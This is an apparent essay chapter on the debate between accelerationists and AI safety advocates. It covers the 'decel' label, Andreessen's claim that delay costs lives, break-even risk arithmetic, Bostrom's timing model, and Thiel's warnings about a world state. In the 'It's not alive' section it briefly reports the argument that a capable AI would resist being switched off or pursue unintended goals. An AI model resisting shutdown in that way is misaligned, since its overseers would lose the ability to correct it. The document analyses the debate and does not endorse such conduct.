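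"Decel" describes views on policy rather than predictions, but it covers just as many different positions. Yudkowsky wants a treaty against large training runs. A supporter of California's SB 53 may want only published safety plans and incident reports. Someone else may oppose AI along with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The argument that a worldwide ban would need constant surveillance is a serious objection to the treaty, but it hardly applies to a law about publishing documents. A critic who calls all three people "decels" can answer the most extreme one and appear to have answered the others.

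Accelerationists often applied these labels broadly. The notes for the Bankless podcast episode *Why e/acc is right with Beff Jezos* listed interviews with AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, under "The Decels". The investor Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Degrowth advocates want to reduce production and consumption to protect the environment, whereas many AI safety advocates hope that controllable AI will create great wealth.

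When they were more serious, the founders drew finer distinctions. Bayeslord complained about people who said e/acc opposed alignment research, which he called valuable "reliability engineering". He wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". By that standard, an alignment researcher who asks for no new government powers is not an enemy. Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at or near zero, so he probably valued alignment mainly as a way to make products work.

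Smith meant something wider by "decel". Most of his essay is about opposition to Covid vaccines and solar power, and he called the anti-nuclear campaign of the 1970s perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. On AI, he focused less on the fear of extinction, which he dismissed as that of "a few online 'rationalists'", than on the common fear of losing jobs. He conceded that most decels would not call themselves that, but he judged people by whether their attitudes tend to slow progress, whatever they intend.

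This test is defensible, but it has to apply to one technology at a time. Yudkowsky objected to slow drug approval, so he would side with Smith about medicine. A commenter on Smith's essay similarly agreed with him about most technology but insisted that "AI is different", and pointed out that many computer scientists shared the fear of extinction.

Smith also did not use "decel" to mean "statist". He praised the government research agency that funded work on mRNA vaccines, and Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. He wrote that progress depends on public science funding as well as private capital. A libertarian who opposes both AI regulation and federal research grants would agree only about private capital.

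### In Washington

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against the "effective acceleration" mentality. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, technology investors looked forward to lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to gain an advantage from regulation.

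Critics of the accelerationists then used "decel" against Trump. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocked effective accelerationists for harming their own cause by supporting him. Since nobody had taken Trump for an AI safety advocate, the insult makes sense only if "decel" means anyone who slows technology down, as Smith had proposed.

### How the targets responded

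The pop star Grimes had already turned the accusation against e/acc in March 2023, when she warned its founders that they were "freaking people out" and pushing those people to "agitate for government regulation". It is hard to establish whether accelerationists' rhetoric made laws more likely, because the pause letter and the release of GPT-4 were alarming people at the same time.

AI safety advocates also criticised accelerationists' motives. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc was a "balm" for highly paid researchers automating other people's jobs, because it let them see themselves as heroes of a cosmic story. His criticism explains why the movement might appeal to someone, but it doesn't show that the movement's claims are false. Calling an opponent a doomer has the same problem.

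Others rejected the label. In *Some reasons to not say doomer*, Ruby, a member of the rationalist community, argued that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can change their mind when the evidence changes, but a "doomer" who does so appears to leave a group. Ruby had noticed people becoming "not-Doomers" in response and had heard another new label, "Foomer". Accelerationists, by contrast, put "e/acc" in their profiles, and Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants of the name.

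People who rejected the label "doomer" had trouble agreeing on a replacement. "AI safety" was the obvious alternative, but Yudkowsky had stopped using it for his own concern because he thought it had come to mean fashionable, short-term problems. Someone suggested "AI pessimist". In an online discussion, one critic offered to switch to any name they agreed on. Until then, the critic preferred "doomers" despite considering it rude, because "AI safety" seemed inaccurate.

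## The accelerationist case that slowing AI costs lives

Accelerationists also argue on moral grounds that if AI will cure diseases and prevent accidents, every month of delay means more deaths, and whoever causes the delay is partly to blame. The investor Marc Andreessen, who helped create the early web browser Mosaic, made the most forceful version of this case in two 2023 essays. Ben Thompson called him "a public intellectual of sorts" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*.

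Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on its website on 6 June, about ten weeks after the pause letter. Fortune covered it the same day. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen told Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October.

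### From growth to "a form of murder"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He credits technology with ending famines and darkness, and believes more of it can solve any material problem.

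He wants markets to direct that technology because, as Hayek argued, the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and a central planner cannot collect it. Prices pass it on without anyone having to collect it. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while everyone else gets the rest. At that rate, a rule that costs an AI company one dollar of its share could cost the public 49 dollars.

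Hayek's argument holds for the knowledge that prices carry, but prices leave out externalities. Nordhaus's figure is an average over past inventions, so it gives little guidance about a technology that might do harm on a new scale.

In the a16z essay, Andreessen cites research that more intelligent people do better in health, work and almost everything else, and he expects AI to give everyone more intelligence. In the manifesto, he calls AI a "universal problem solver" and lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death it could fix. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". A 404 Media headline presented this as a claim about regulation, but he wrote "any deceleration", which would include a company's own decision to wait.

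Safety advocates can hardly object when Andreessen counts the people who die while AI is delayed, because Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 2008 against slow drug approval, counting the patients who die while regulators deliberate. Calling such deaths "murder" is harder to justify. A murderer intends to kill, and most people would blame a cancer death on the cancer, even if a government had cut research funding or a talented scientist had retired early. Without the word, Andreessen still has a serious point, that anyone who proposes a delay should count the people who may die during it.

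Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics, applied the accusation that slowing AI kills people to California's regulators of driverless cars. Taken literally, it would make them killers for restricting cars that might prevent crashes. He expected Noah Smith to take the more practical view that when companies lie to regulators about accidents, the public trusts them less, which also slows adoption. If that is right, penalties for lying could bring driverless cars into wide use sooner, so restricting one company does not always slow the technology.

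### The manifesto's list of enemies

In a section of the manifesto titled "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He describes "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades – against technology and against life", conducted, he says, "under varying names like 'existential risk'". He lists eleven more names, including "sustainability", "Precautionary Principle", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth".

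He believes that many of the ideas behind this campaign come from Communism. That poorly explains the origins of the worry about superintelligent AI, much of which developed among the fiercely anti-government Extropians. He also attacks a "nihilistic wish" among elites for fewer people and more death, but AI safety advocates want the opposite, because they fear that AI will kill people.

Most of the enemies he names are ideas or conditions, such as stagnation, central planning and regulatory capture, and he invites people who hold the wrong ideas to join him. But he also describes credentialed experts as delusional and unaccountable, which blurs the distinction between bad ideas and bad people.

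Andreessen is harshest on the precautionary principle. He blames it for stopping civilian nuclear power, and recalls President Nixon's call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with.

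### "It's not alive"

In the a16z essay in June, Andreessen had rejected four of the five fears about AI he discussed: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He called the fear of extinction a category error. He argued that animals fight to survive because they evolved to over billions of years, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. AI "doesn't have goals", he wrote, because "it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

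Something can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program chooses the moves most likely to win and counters its opponent's attempts to stop it. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a post on the blog of Point Nine, another venture capital firm, said Andreessen's sentence deserved a prize for the number of doubtful assumptions it contained.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, replied that the scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want it to melt down. He added that the biologists in Wuhan did not want the Covid pandemic, though nobody has proved that the virus came from their laboratory. Chernobyl is a good answer to Andreessen's point that people own and control AI, because people owned and controlled the reactor too. But it is better evidence that AI could cause serious accidents than that it could cause extinction, which most worried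 researchers expect only from an AI that pursues its own aims.

Patel's readers argued about whether AI could have such aims. One pointed out that developers train a language model to minimise a "loss function", a measure of its errors, and that this training might produce further goals nobody intended. Another sided with Andreessen and called today's models statistical programs. This reader argued that imagining a program that escapes control does not show that anyone could make one.

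Andreessen is right that AI did not inherit a survival instinct from evolution. His opponents think that a capable system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

### The comparison with a millenarian cult

Andreessen also tried to explain why so many people, including some leading AI researchers, believed in the danger. He suggested that some wanted credit for the importance of their work and that others made a living from fear, an accusation he based on the economists' story of "Baptists" and "bootleggers". He wrote in the a16z essay that the rest belonged to a cult.

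He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society and that a devoted group will bring it about or survive it, and added references to AI in brackets. The arrival of AI became the upheaval, and bans and airstrikes on datacenters became the dramatic events that believers think can change the world. He also listed nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky never proposed.

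The comparison to religion has some basis, since Yudkowsky offered the Singularity as an interim meaning of life in 1996. But he wanted AI as fast as possible then, and the accelerationists have kept more of that tone than he has. Andreessen opens the manifesto by bringing "the good news", expects an "intelligence takeoff" and ends with a list of patron saints, including Beff Jezos and Nick Land. A resemblance to religion does not make either side wrong about AI. Andreessen conceded earlier in the June essay that he could not just attack people's motives and had to answer their arguments.

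### The missing losses

In June, Andreessen accepted one fear about AI, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He wanted the police to enforce existing laws and defenders to use AI as well. He thought the greatest risk was that China would overtake the West, which gave him another reason to develop AI faster.

Gary Marcus, a founder of two AI companies who also calls himself a techno-optimist, complained that Andreessen's manifesto leaves out technology's failures, such as Chernobyl, thalidomide and the threat of nuclear war. He also complained that it doesn't acknowledge that airworthiness rules have made flying extremely safe. Marcus slightly overstated his case when he added that Andreessen cites no empirical study, because Nordhaus's estimate comes from one.

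Andreessen counts the lives AI could save from disease, crashes and war, but he subtracts none for the misuse he had acknowledged four months earlier. He also leaves out extinction, which earlier inventions hardly ever threatened and which would outweigh every gain even at a fairly low probability. This omission is consistent only if he thinks the probability of extinction is practically zero, so his case depends heavily on the claim that AI cannot have goals.

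### Counting the lives lost to delay

Our World in Data puts deaths worldwide in 2025 at 63 million, and the United Nations, in a text published by Scoop, put the world's population at nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of about 60 million deaths a year, and a one-year delay postpones this benefit by a year, 6 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. By this rough calculation, the delay would kill about 0.07 per cent of humanity.

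A 0.07 per cent chance of extinction costs the same number of lives on average. The delay therefore saves lives overall if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. The general rule is:

break-even reduction = (share of deaths AI would prevent × deaths per year × years of delay) ÷ world population

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even for a one-year delay | Break-even for a ten-year delay |
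|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.7 points | 7.3 points |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the tenth is an assumption. Using 63 million deaths instead of 60 million only raises 0.07 to 0.08.

Someone who shares Scott Alexander's estimate of a 33 per cent risk would accept a one-year delay only if it cut the risk to 32.93 per cent or lower. Verdon, who puts the risk at or near zero, could not accept any delay on these terms, because it would have to remove more risk than he thinks exists.

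But even a high risk justifies waiting only if the delay reduces it. If researchers learn nothing useful during the year, or the work moves to another country, the risk stays the same and the 6 million people die without any benefit. If a less careful developer takes the lead, those people die and the risk increases. Belrose's objection to the pause letter and Andreessen's warning about China are both arguments that a delay could fail in one of these ways. Neither depends on the number of lives AI might save, and someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could accept both.

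The calculation probably overstates the harm of a pause like the one in the 2023 letter, because doctors and researchers would have kept the AI they already had. New treatments also need clinical trials and take years to reach most patients, so a one-year delay in AI may delay them by much less than a year. Andreessen now expects slower change too, arguing in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) that both utopians and doomers expect too much too soon from a messy world of 8 billion people.

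Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even point further, because many of the people who die each year are old. If each prevented death adds ten years of life, and extinction would take forty years from the average person, a one-year delay needs to remove only about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Counting future generations would lower it again, since extinction would prevent them from living.

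Other omitted considerations strengthen the case for speed. AI could make billions of people richer and healthier, including those whose deaths it would not prevent in any given year, and a delay would postpone those gains too. It could also help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. A delay would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer, which matters more if they are large.

### Bostrom's surgery

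The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out a much more detailed version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he asks what would give the people alive now the longest and best lives.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years. If there is a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, they could expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

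This compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. Bostrom then lets safety improve over time. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If waiting does not reduce the risk, people alive today do best with an immediate launch even at a risk of 95 per cent, because they would otherwise die of something else.

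The shorter waits rely on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom assumes everyone has the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years they have left on average. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the extra safety work would save more lives than would be lost to ordinary deaths that year, so a lower death rate justifies a longer wait. With the actual death rate and his other assumptions unchanged, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years.

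In many of Bostrom's cases, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then hold it back for some months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He warns that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that a badly designed pause could produce useless paperwork or push the work into military programmes. He also leaves out future generations, although he showed in 2003 that a very long delay can be worthwhile for their sake if it reduces existential risk.

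In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this omission is reckless. He also objects that Bostrom treats people as if they cared mainly about how long and how comfortably they live. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. But a long delay also imposes a risk on people who may not have agreed to it, particularly the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch because they may not live to see a later one.

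## The case that controlling AI requires a dangerous state

If most of humanity refused to consent to superintelligence, as Häggström would allow, somebody would still have to stop the rest from building it. Many libertarians fear whoever holds that power more than they fear AI. Barnett's warning about a world police state was one version of the objection, and it has four steps:

1. People could build dangerous AI almost anywhere.
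2. A ban must therefore hold everywhere, because one exempt country is enough to cause the catastrophe.
3. To enforce the ban, some authority must track chips and computing across the world and be ready to use force against anyone who cheats.
4. An authority this strong would have no rival. Other tyrannies have lost wars to foreign powers or lost their people to freer neighbours, but a government of the whole world has no foreigners or neighbours. If it became a tyranny, it might remain one forever.

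Someone could accept that AI might kill everyone and still make this argument, if they thought the state needed to control AI would be about as bad.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a former MIRI donor, is the argument's best-known advocate, and he puts it in religious terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who will appear near the end of the world, posing as a saviour. Thiel uses the name for a ruler or system that governs everyone.

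In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel discusses two stories from the early 1900s in which a world ruler takes power, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and one by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. Neither gives a convincing reason why anyone would submit. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied the reason, because people frightened enough of Armageddon will obey anyone who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. He argues that a world government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to prevent dangerous AI. He compares it to East Germany with no escape, and expects very high taxes because nobody could move away to avoid them.

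Peter Thiel called "one-world governance" the default political answer to every existential risk in a June 2025 New York Times interview, quoted in d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. In four private lectures in San Francisco that September, he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). A 2026 essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things* is milder. In it, according to Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), the legionnaires do not know whom they serve, and campaign in good faith for treaties and regulators that a later tyrant could take over.

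The milder charge is more plausible, since Yudkowsky wants a treaty between states and does not oppose most of science. Thiel does not dismiss the danger from AI. He told his Hoover interviewer that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but much more about the Antichrist because nobody else worries about him. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it does not show that the danger is large.

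*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, restates Thiel's case without the theology. It begins with the observation that totalitarian governments often gain power by exaggerating a threat. AI safety advocates ask for costly measures against a threat that Thiel considers exaggerated. He also sees almost no source of economic growth other than AI, and without growth people would fight over a fixed stock of wealth. In remarks the post collects, he guesses that AI will matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. Anyone who expects so little from AI will see hardly any extinction risk to weigh against the risk of tyranny, so Thiel's conclusion depends on an estimate that safety advocates dispute.

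Lichtenberg complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* accuses him of helping to build the state he fears. Thiel concedes something similar about the United States, which he sees as both the likeliest "katechon", a Greek word for the force that holds the Antichrist back, and the likeliest Antichrist, because anything strong enough to resist a world state could become one. By that reasoning, an America that wins the AI race needs watching as closely as any international regulator.

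### Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Critics usually cite Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as proof that safety advocates favour such a state. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball, and devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has become much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that records what they do.

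Bostrom argued that the more probable the hypothesis is, the more reason we have to want strong surveillance and global governance, though he acknowledged that both could serve a tyrant. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true or ask anyone to build the panopticon. He considered halting all technology unrealistic and preferred to slow only dangerous inventions.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, reports most of this fairly. But he adds that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance is worth the sacrifice, citing a news item on the website Futurism rather than Bostrom's paper. The critics are still right to take the paper seriously, because anyone sure of its hypothesis would have a strong reason to want what Thiel fears.

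### Who could build dangerous AI, and where

The first step of the argument is currently weak. In 2023, Zvi counted at most four organisations that could train a model beyond GPT-4, and the largest training runs still need many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide.

Falling costs will strengthen the case. At the rates of improvement in chips and algorithms that Belrose and Barnett cited, the cost of training halves about every seven months. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in about six years and $10,000 in under ten. This is a rough estimate, and a ban would slow the research that improves algorithms, but it supports a prediction by Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) predicts that the limit on the computing power people may own will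 keep dropping until officials seize computers they once allowed. The longer a ban lasts, the closer its enforcement would come to the keystroke monitoring Thiel described.

Whether a ban must hold everywhere also depends on who supplies the chips. The most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company. For some years, an agreement between the United States, China and a handful of suppliers could cover nearly all large training runs, whatever other governments did.

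The difficulty is getting those two countries to agree. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV asked for international regulation of AI, and Thiel told an audience in Aspen, Colorado, that this made the pope an unwitting agent of China. Thiel reasoned that some Americans might listen to the pope and slow down, but the Chinese would not (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). A treaty that also bound China would answer this objection, but Thiel regards such a treaty as the road to a world state, so his two arguments leave no form of restraint that he could accept.

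Thierer does not expect governments to restrict themselves at all. He notes that the British government announced its plan to "turbocharge growth" through AI on the day the pause letter appeared, having recently set aside £900 million for research computing. That is good evidence of what governments wanted in 2023, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they came to believe the technology might kill their own citizens.

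### Lessons from arms control

The record of earlier weapons treaties supports both sides. Thierer recalls that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately started a huge secret biological weapons programme. South Africa and Iraq cheated too. But he notes that the convention has no real means of enforcement, so its failures are as much an argument for inspectors as against treaties. While several nuclear treaties were in force, the world's nuclear arsenal shrank from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. Thierer doubts that anyone can tell how much of this reduction was due to the treaties, because the extreme expense of nuclear weapons was also a reason to cut them.

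Uranium is easier to police than chips. It has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can account for the metal without monitoring people who use the electricity. AI chips can do almost any kind of calculation. An inspector may have to examine a customer's work to tell a forbidden training run from a weather forecast, and nobody has yet proved a way to do this that keeps the work private. A cap on the size of datacentres would be much less intrusive, since inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use. It would burden cloud companies but not households, at least until small machines became dangerous.

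States have used force to stop weapons programmes without creating a world government. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without international authorisation, and was widely condemned. Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike on a rogue datacentre would be a similar act, but backed by a treaty. (Thierer wrongly includes nuclear weapons among the means Yudkowsky proposed.) The precedent suggests that enforcement does not require a world state, but it does little to allay fears of war, since the country that built the datacentre might have nuclear weapons.

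The fourth step is the weakest if control takes the form of a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites, and remained rivals with separate armies, courts and taxes. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors report to governments and cannot command them. Nobody in such a system holds the unchecked power that Thiel describes. A more likely danger is that each government would use the treaty to justify watching its own people.

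The danger depends heavily on how long the controls must last. Yudkowsky hopes that a ban will give people time to develop much more intelligent humans, who might then build AI safely. Landau-Taylor allows 25 years to invent the technology and 25 more for the children to grow up, but he considers even this wildly optimistic and thinks a century or several is more realistic. Over a hundred years, the agency enforcing the ban could accumulate powers and become very different from the one its founders designed.

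Thierer calls global control of AI both unworkable and dangerous. These objections are in tension, because a regime that nobody joins cannot oppress the world. But a failed attempt could still do harm if governments gained surveillance powers at home while secret AI projects continued elsewhere, which seems a more realistic fear than a successful world state.

### Chau on "Frontier AI Regulation"

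Critics have applied the same argument to far smaller proposals. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them from AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on governing the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Brian Chau responded in his newsletter, From the New World, with *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*. He claimed that people connected to effective altruism had independently concluded that "total authoritarianism is necessary".

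The paper proposes that experts set safety standards for frontier models, that developers register with the government and report to it, and that some authority ensure compliance. The standards would include risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring afterwards. The options it considers for enforcement range from a supervisor that can impose penalties to a licence requirement for developers. Licensing is a real departure from permissionless innovation, and libertarians have good reason to fight it. But the United States already licenses airlines and nuclear plants without being totalitarian, and the paper proposes no world government and no surveillance of private computers. Chau admits that the plan targets AI and hardware companies and spares ordinary users.

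His better point concerns the three difficulties that Anderljung and colleagues list: models develop unexpected abilities, developers cannot reliably make a released model safe, and dangerous abilities spread as people copy or steal models. Chau calls these synonyms for freedom. The third does point to a real weakness in the plan, because a licence does not stop someone who already has a copy. If dangerous models became cheap and common, supporters of the plan would have to accept the danger or extend the controls to many more people. Chau also fears that regulators would use the companies to censor individuals, as he believes they did with social media.

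A supporter of regulation can answer that the four-step argument assumes the goal is to prevent, with near certainty, every dangerous system from being built. Only that goal requires a ban that holds everywhere. A law for the few companies most likely to build such a system could lower the risk without eliminating it, and supporting that law doesn't commit anyone to going further. Thierer accepts limited measures of this kind. He allows that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary rules, and he favours professional standards and agreements between small groups of countries. Whether modest laws tend to grow is a separate dispute, covered in the sections on California's bills.

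### How governments might use the power

Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Thierer quotes describing global totalitarianism as "its own existential risk", accepts that AI companies may endanger the world but argues that governments, even democratic ones, would not improve matters. Politicians answer to voters in one country until the next election, and most of the people extinction would harm are foreigners or not yet born. He therefore expects governments to neglect the risk and use AI for purposes that reward them, such as weapons and favours for well-organised groups.

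His main example is nuclear technology, since governments restricted civilian nuclear power while they raced to build bombs. He also says that the National Environmental Policy Act, a victory for the American environmental movement, now obstructs clean energy. The law requires lengthy reviews before construction and, according to Tabarrok, exempts oil and gas projects but not solar and wind farms.

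One reply is that companies are shortsighted too. Tabarrok answers that markets put a price on the future: a farmer about to retire will not exhaust his soil, because a buyer would pay less for the farm. This holds for losses that the owner bears. But a company can lose no more than its entire value, however many people its product kills, so its share price leaves out most of the harm in a catastrophe. His argument about politicians is also weaker for extinction than for climate change, because they would die along with everyone else and so would have a selfish reason to act if they thought the danger was close.

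Landau-Taylor worries about what governments would do if they came to believe in the power of AI. He points out that warnings about superintelligence helped inspire the founders of OpenAI and brought DeepMind its early investors, so people who feared the technology sped it up. In 2013, he says, he asked the head of MIRI and another leading rationalist whether publicizing the risks might have that effect. Both thought it quite possible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects warning officials to backfire too, because a government that learns that AI will decide the future will develop it for the military, probably with the same researchers, rather than regulate it to a halt.

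Landau-Taylor claims that the United States has reacted this way to every powerful new technology for a hundred years. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since President Nixon renounced them in 1969, but only after the country had spent about 25 years developing them. The outcome for AI probably depends on whether officials believe both halves of the warning, that superintelligence would be decisive and that nobody could control it. If they believe the first half but think the owner could control it, they have every reason to build it first. If they believe both, winning the race gains them nothing. The first half is easier to believe and more flattering to officials. A later section covers what governments did in 2026.

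### Weighing tyranny against extinction

All these arguments compare one catastrophe with another, and a simple rule shows where people disagree. Control is worth having if:

fall in extinction risk > weight × rise in the risk of permanent tyranny

The weight is how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction, where 0 means not bad at all and 1 means equally bad.

Suppose a system of control lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 3. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the added risk counts as 1.5 points, which is less than 2, so control is worthwhile. If tyranny is 0.8 times as bad, the added risk counts as 2.4 points, and control does more harm than good. The answer changes at two-thirds, so two people who agree on every fact about AI and government could still reach opposite conclusions.

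Someone who cares mostly about the distant future will probably choose a weight near 1, because a permanent tyranny could destroy humanity's prospects almost as completely as extinction. A lower weight makes sense for people who think life under such a regime would still be worth living, or who doubt that any regime lasts forever. Some opponents of AI regulation would rather see humanity extinct than permanently enslaved, so their weight is above 1.

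The two risks are at least as uncertain as the weight. If Thierer is right that global control is unworkable, it would not reduce extinction risk, and no increase in the risk of tyranny would be justified. The risk of tyranny may also be high without control. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* points out that many people in the industry expect an unregulated race to end with one AI project dominating the world. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whose views the essay discusses, replied that he thinks this outcome unlikely. If control made it less likely, control could reduce both risks, and the weight would not matter. A narrow law can also be worthwhile at a high weight. One that cut extinction risk by 0.2 points and raised the risk of tyranny by 0.05 would be worthwhile at any weight below 4.

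The rule leaves out the people who would die while a ban delayed useful AI. By the earlier calculation, if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a ten-year delay would cause as many deaths as 0.7 points of extinction risk. For someone who counts only people alive today, this raises the harm from control in the first example from 1.5 points to 2.2, so control would fail even at a weight of 0.5.

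## The charge of betrayal from former allies, and the answer of safety advocates

Some of those who fear a dangerous state once shared a mailing list or a blog with the people they now criticise. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, and Robin Hanson, who once blogged with Yudkowsky, think that people who fear AI have given up something the early movement got right, though the two disagree about what it was.

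### More's proactionary principle

At 17, Yudkowsky urged More's mailing list to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. More had made "Practical Optimism" one of the Extropian principles, and in 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. *AI and Human Change*, the announcement of a 2026 debate, sums it up as "progress guided by informed risk-taking". Under the proactionary principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should judge the danger by evidence instead of popular fear, count the benefits people would lose, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

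More thinks that people who fear AI consider only its risks. He titled a 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", and he put the complaint to Yudkowsky in January 2026, in an online debate that also included the transhumanists Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex, More said that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the debate, also reports his objection that stopping AI would require a global authoritarian regime. And he could not see why many AIs with different starting points and training would all turn against humanity.

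Yudkowsky answered the last objection with the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but still won't give you a billion dollars. Similarly, an AI with a thousand aims, none of them friendly to people, would treat people much as an AI with one aim would. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks complicated goals make an AI safe, but it doesn't explain why none of the aims would be friendly, which was closer to More's question. On her page about the event, *Human AI*, Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of "treating speculation as prediction".

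More's complaint is about reasoning, then, and Yudkowsky could answer it on More's own terms, because the proactionary principle allows restrictions. Someone who believed that AI would almost certainly kill everyone could follow each of the principle's steps and arrive at a ban, since nobody would be alive to benefit from the technology. More rejects that belief. The futurist David Wood, replying to More's essay in *The rise of AI* (2023), wanted a study of where regulation had worked and where it had gone wrong, and a close look at how AI is unprecedented. More thanked him in a comment but disputed his first point.

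"Betrayal" is probably too strong a word for how these four see each other. The announcement called them "four longtime friends", and Vita-More said cheerfully that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned" either. Other admirers of progress have quarrelled more bitterly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) told Pinker, a psychologist who has written at length about human progress, that his public writing on AI was dishonourable.

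### Hanson on strange descendants

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called Yudkowsky "my co-blogger" and said that people should usually wait until a problem appears in substantial form before working on it. In his view, anyone who wants to start earlier has to argue for an exception.

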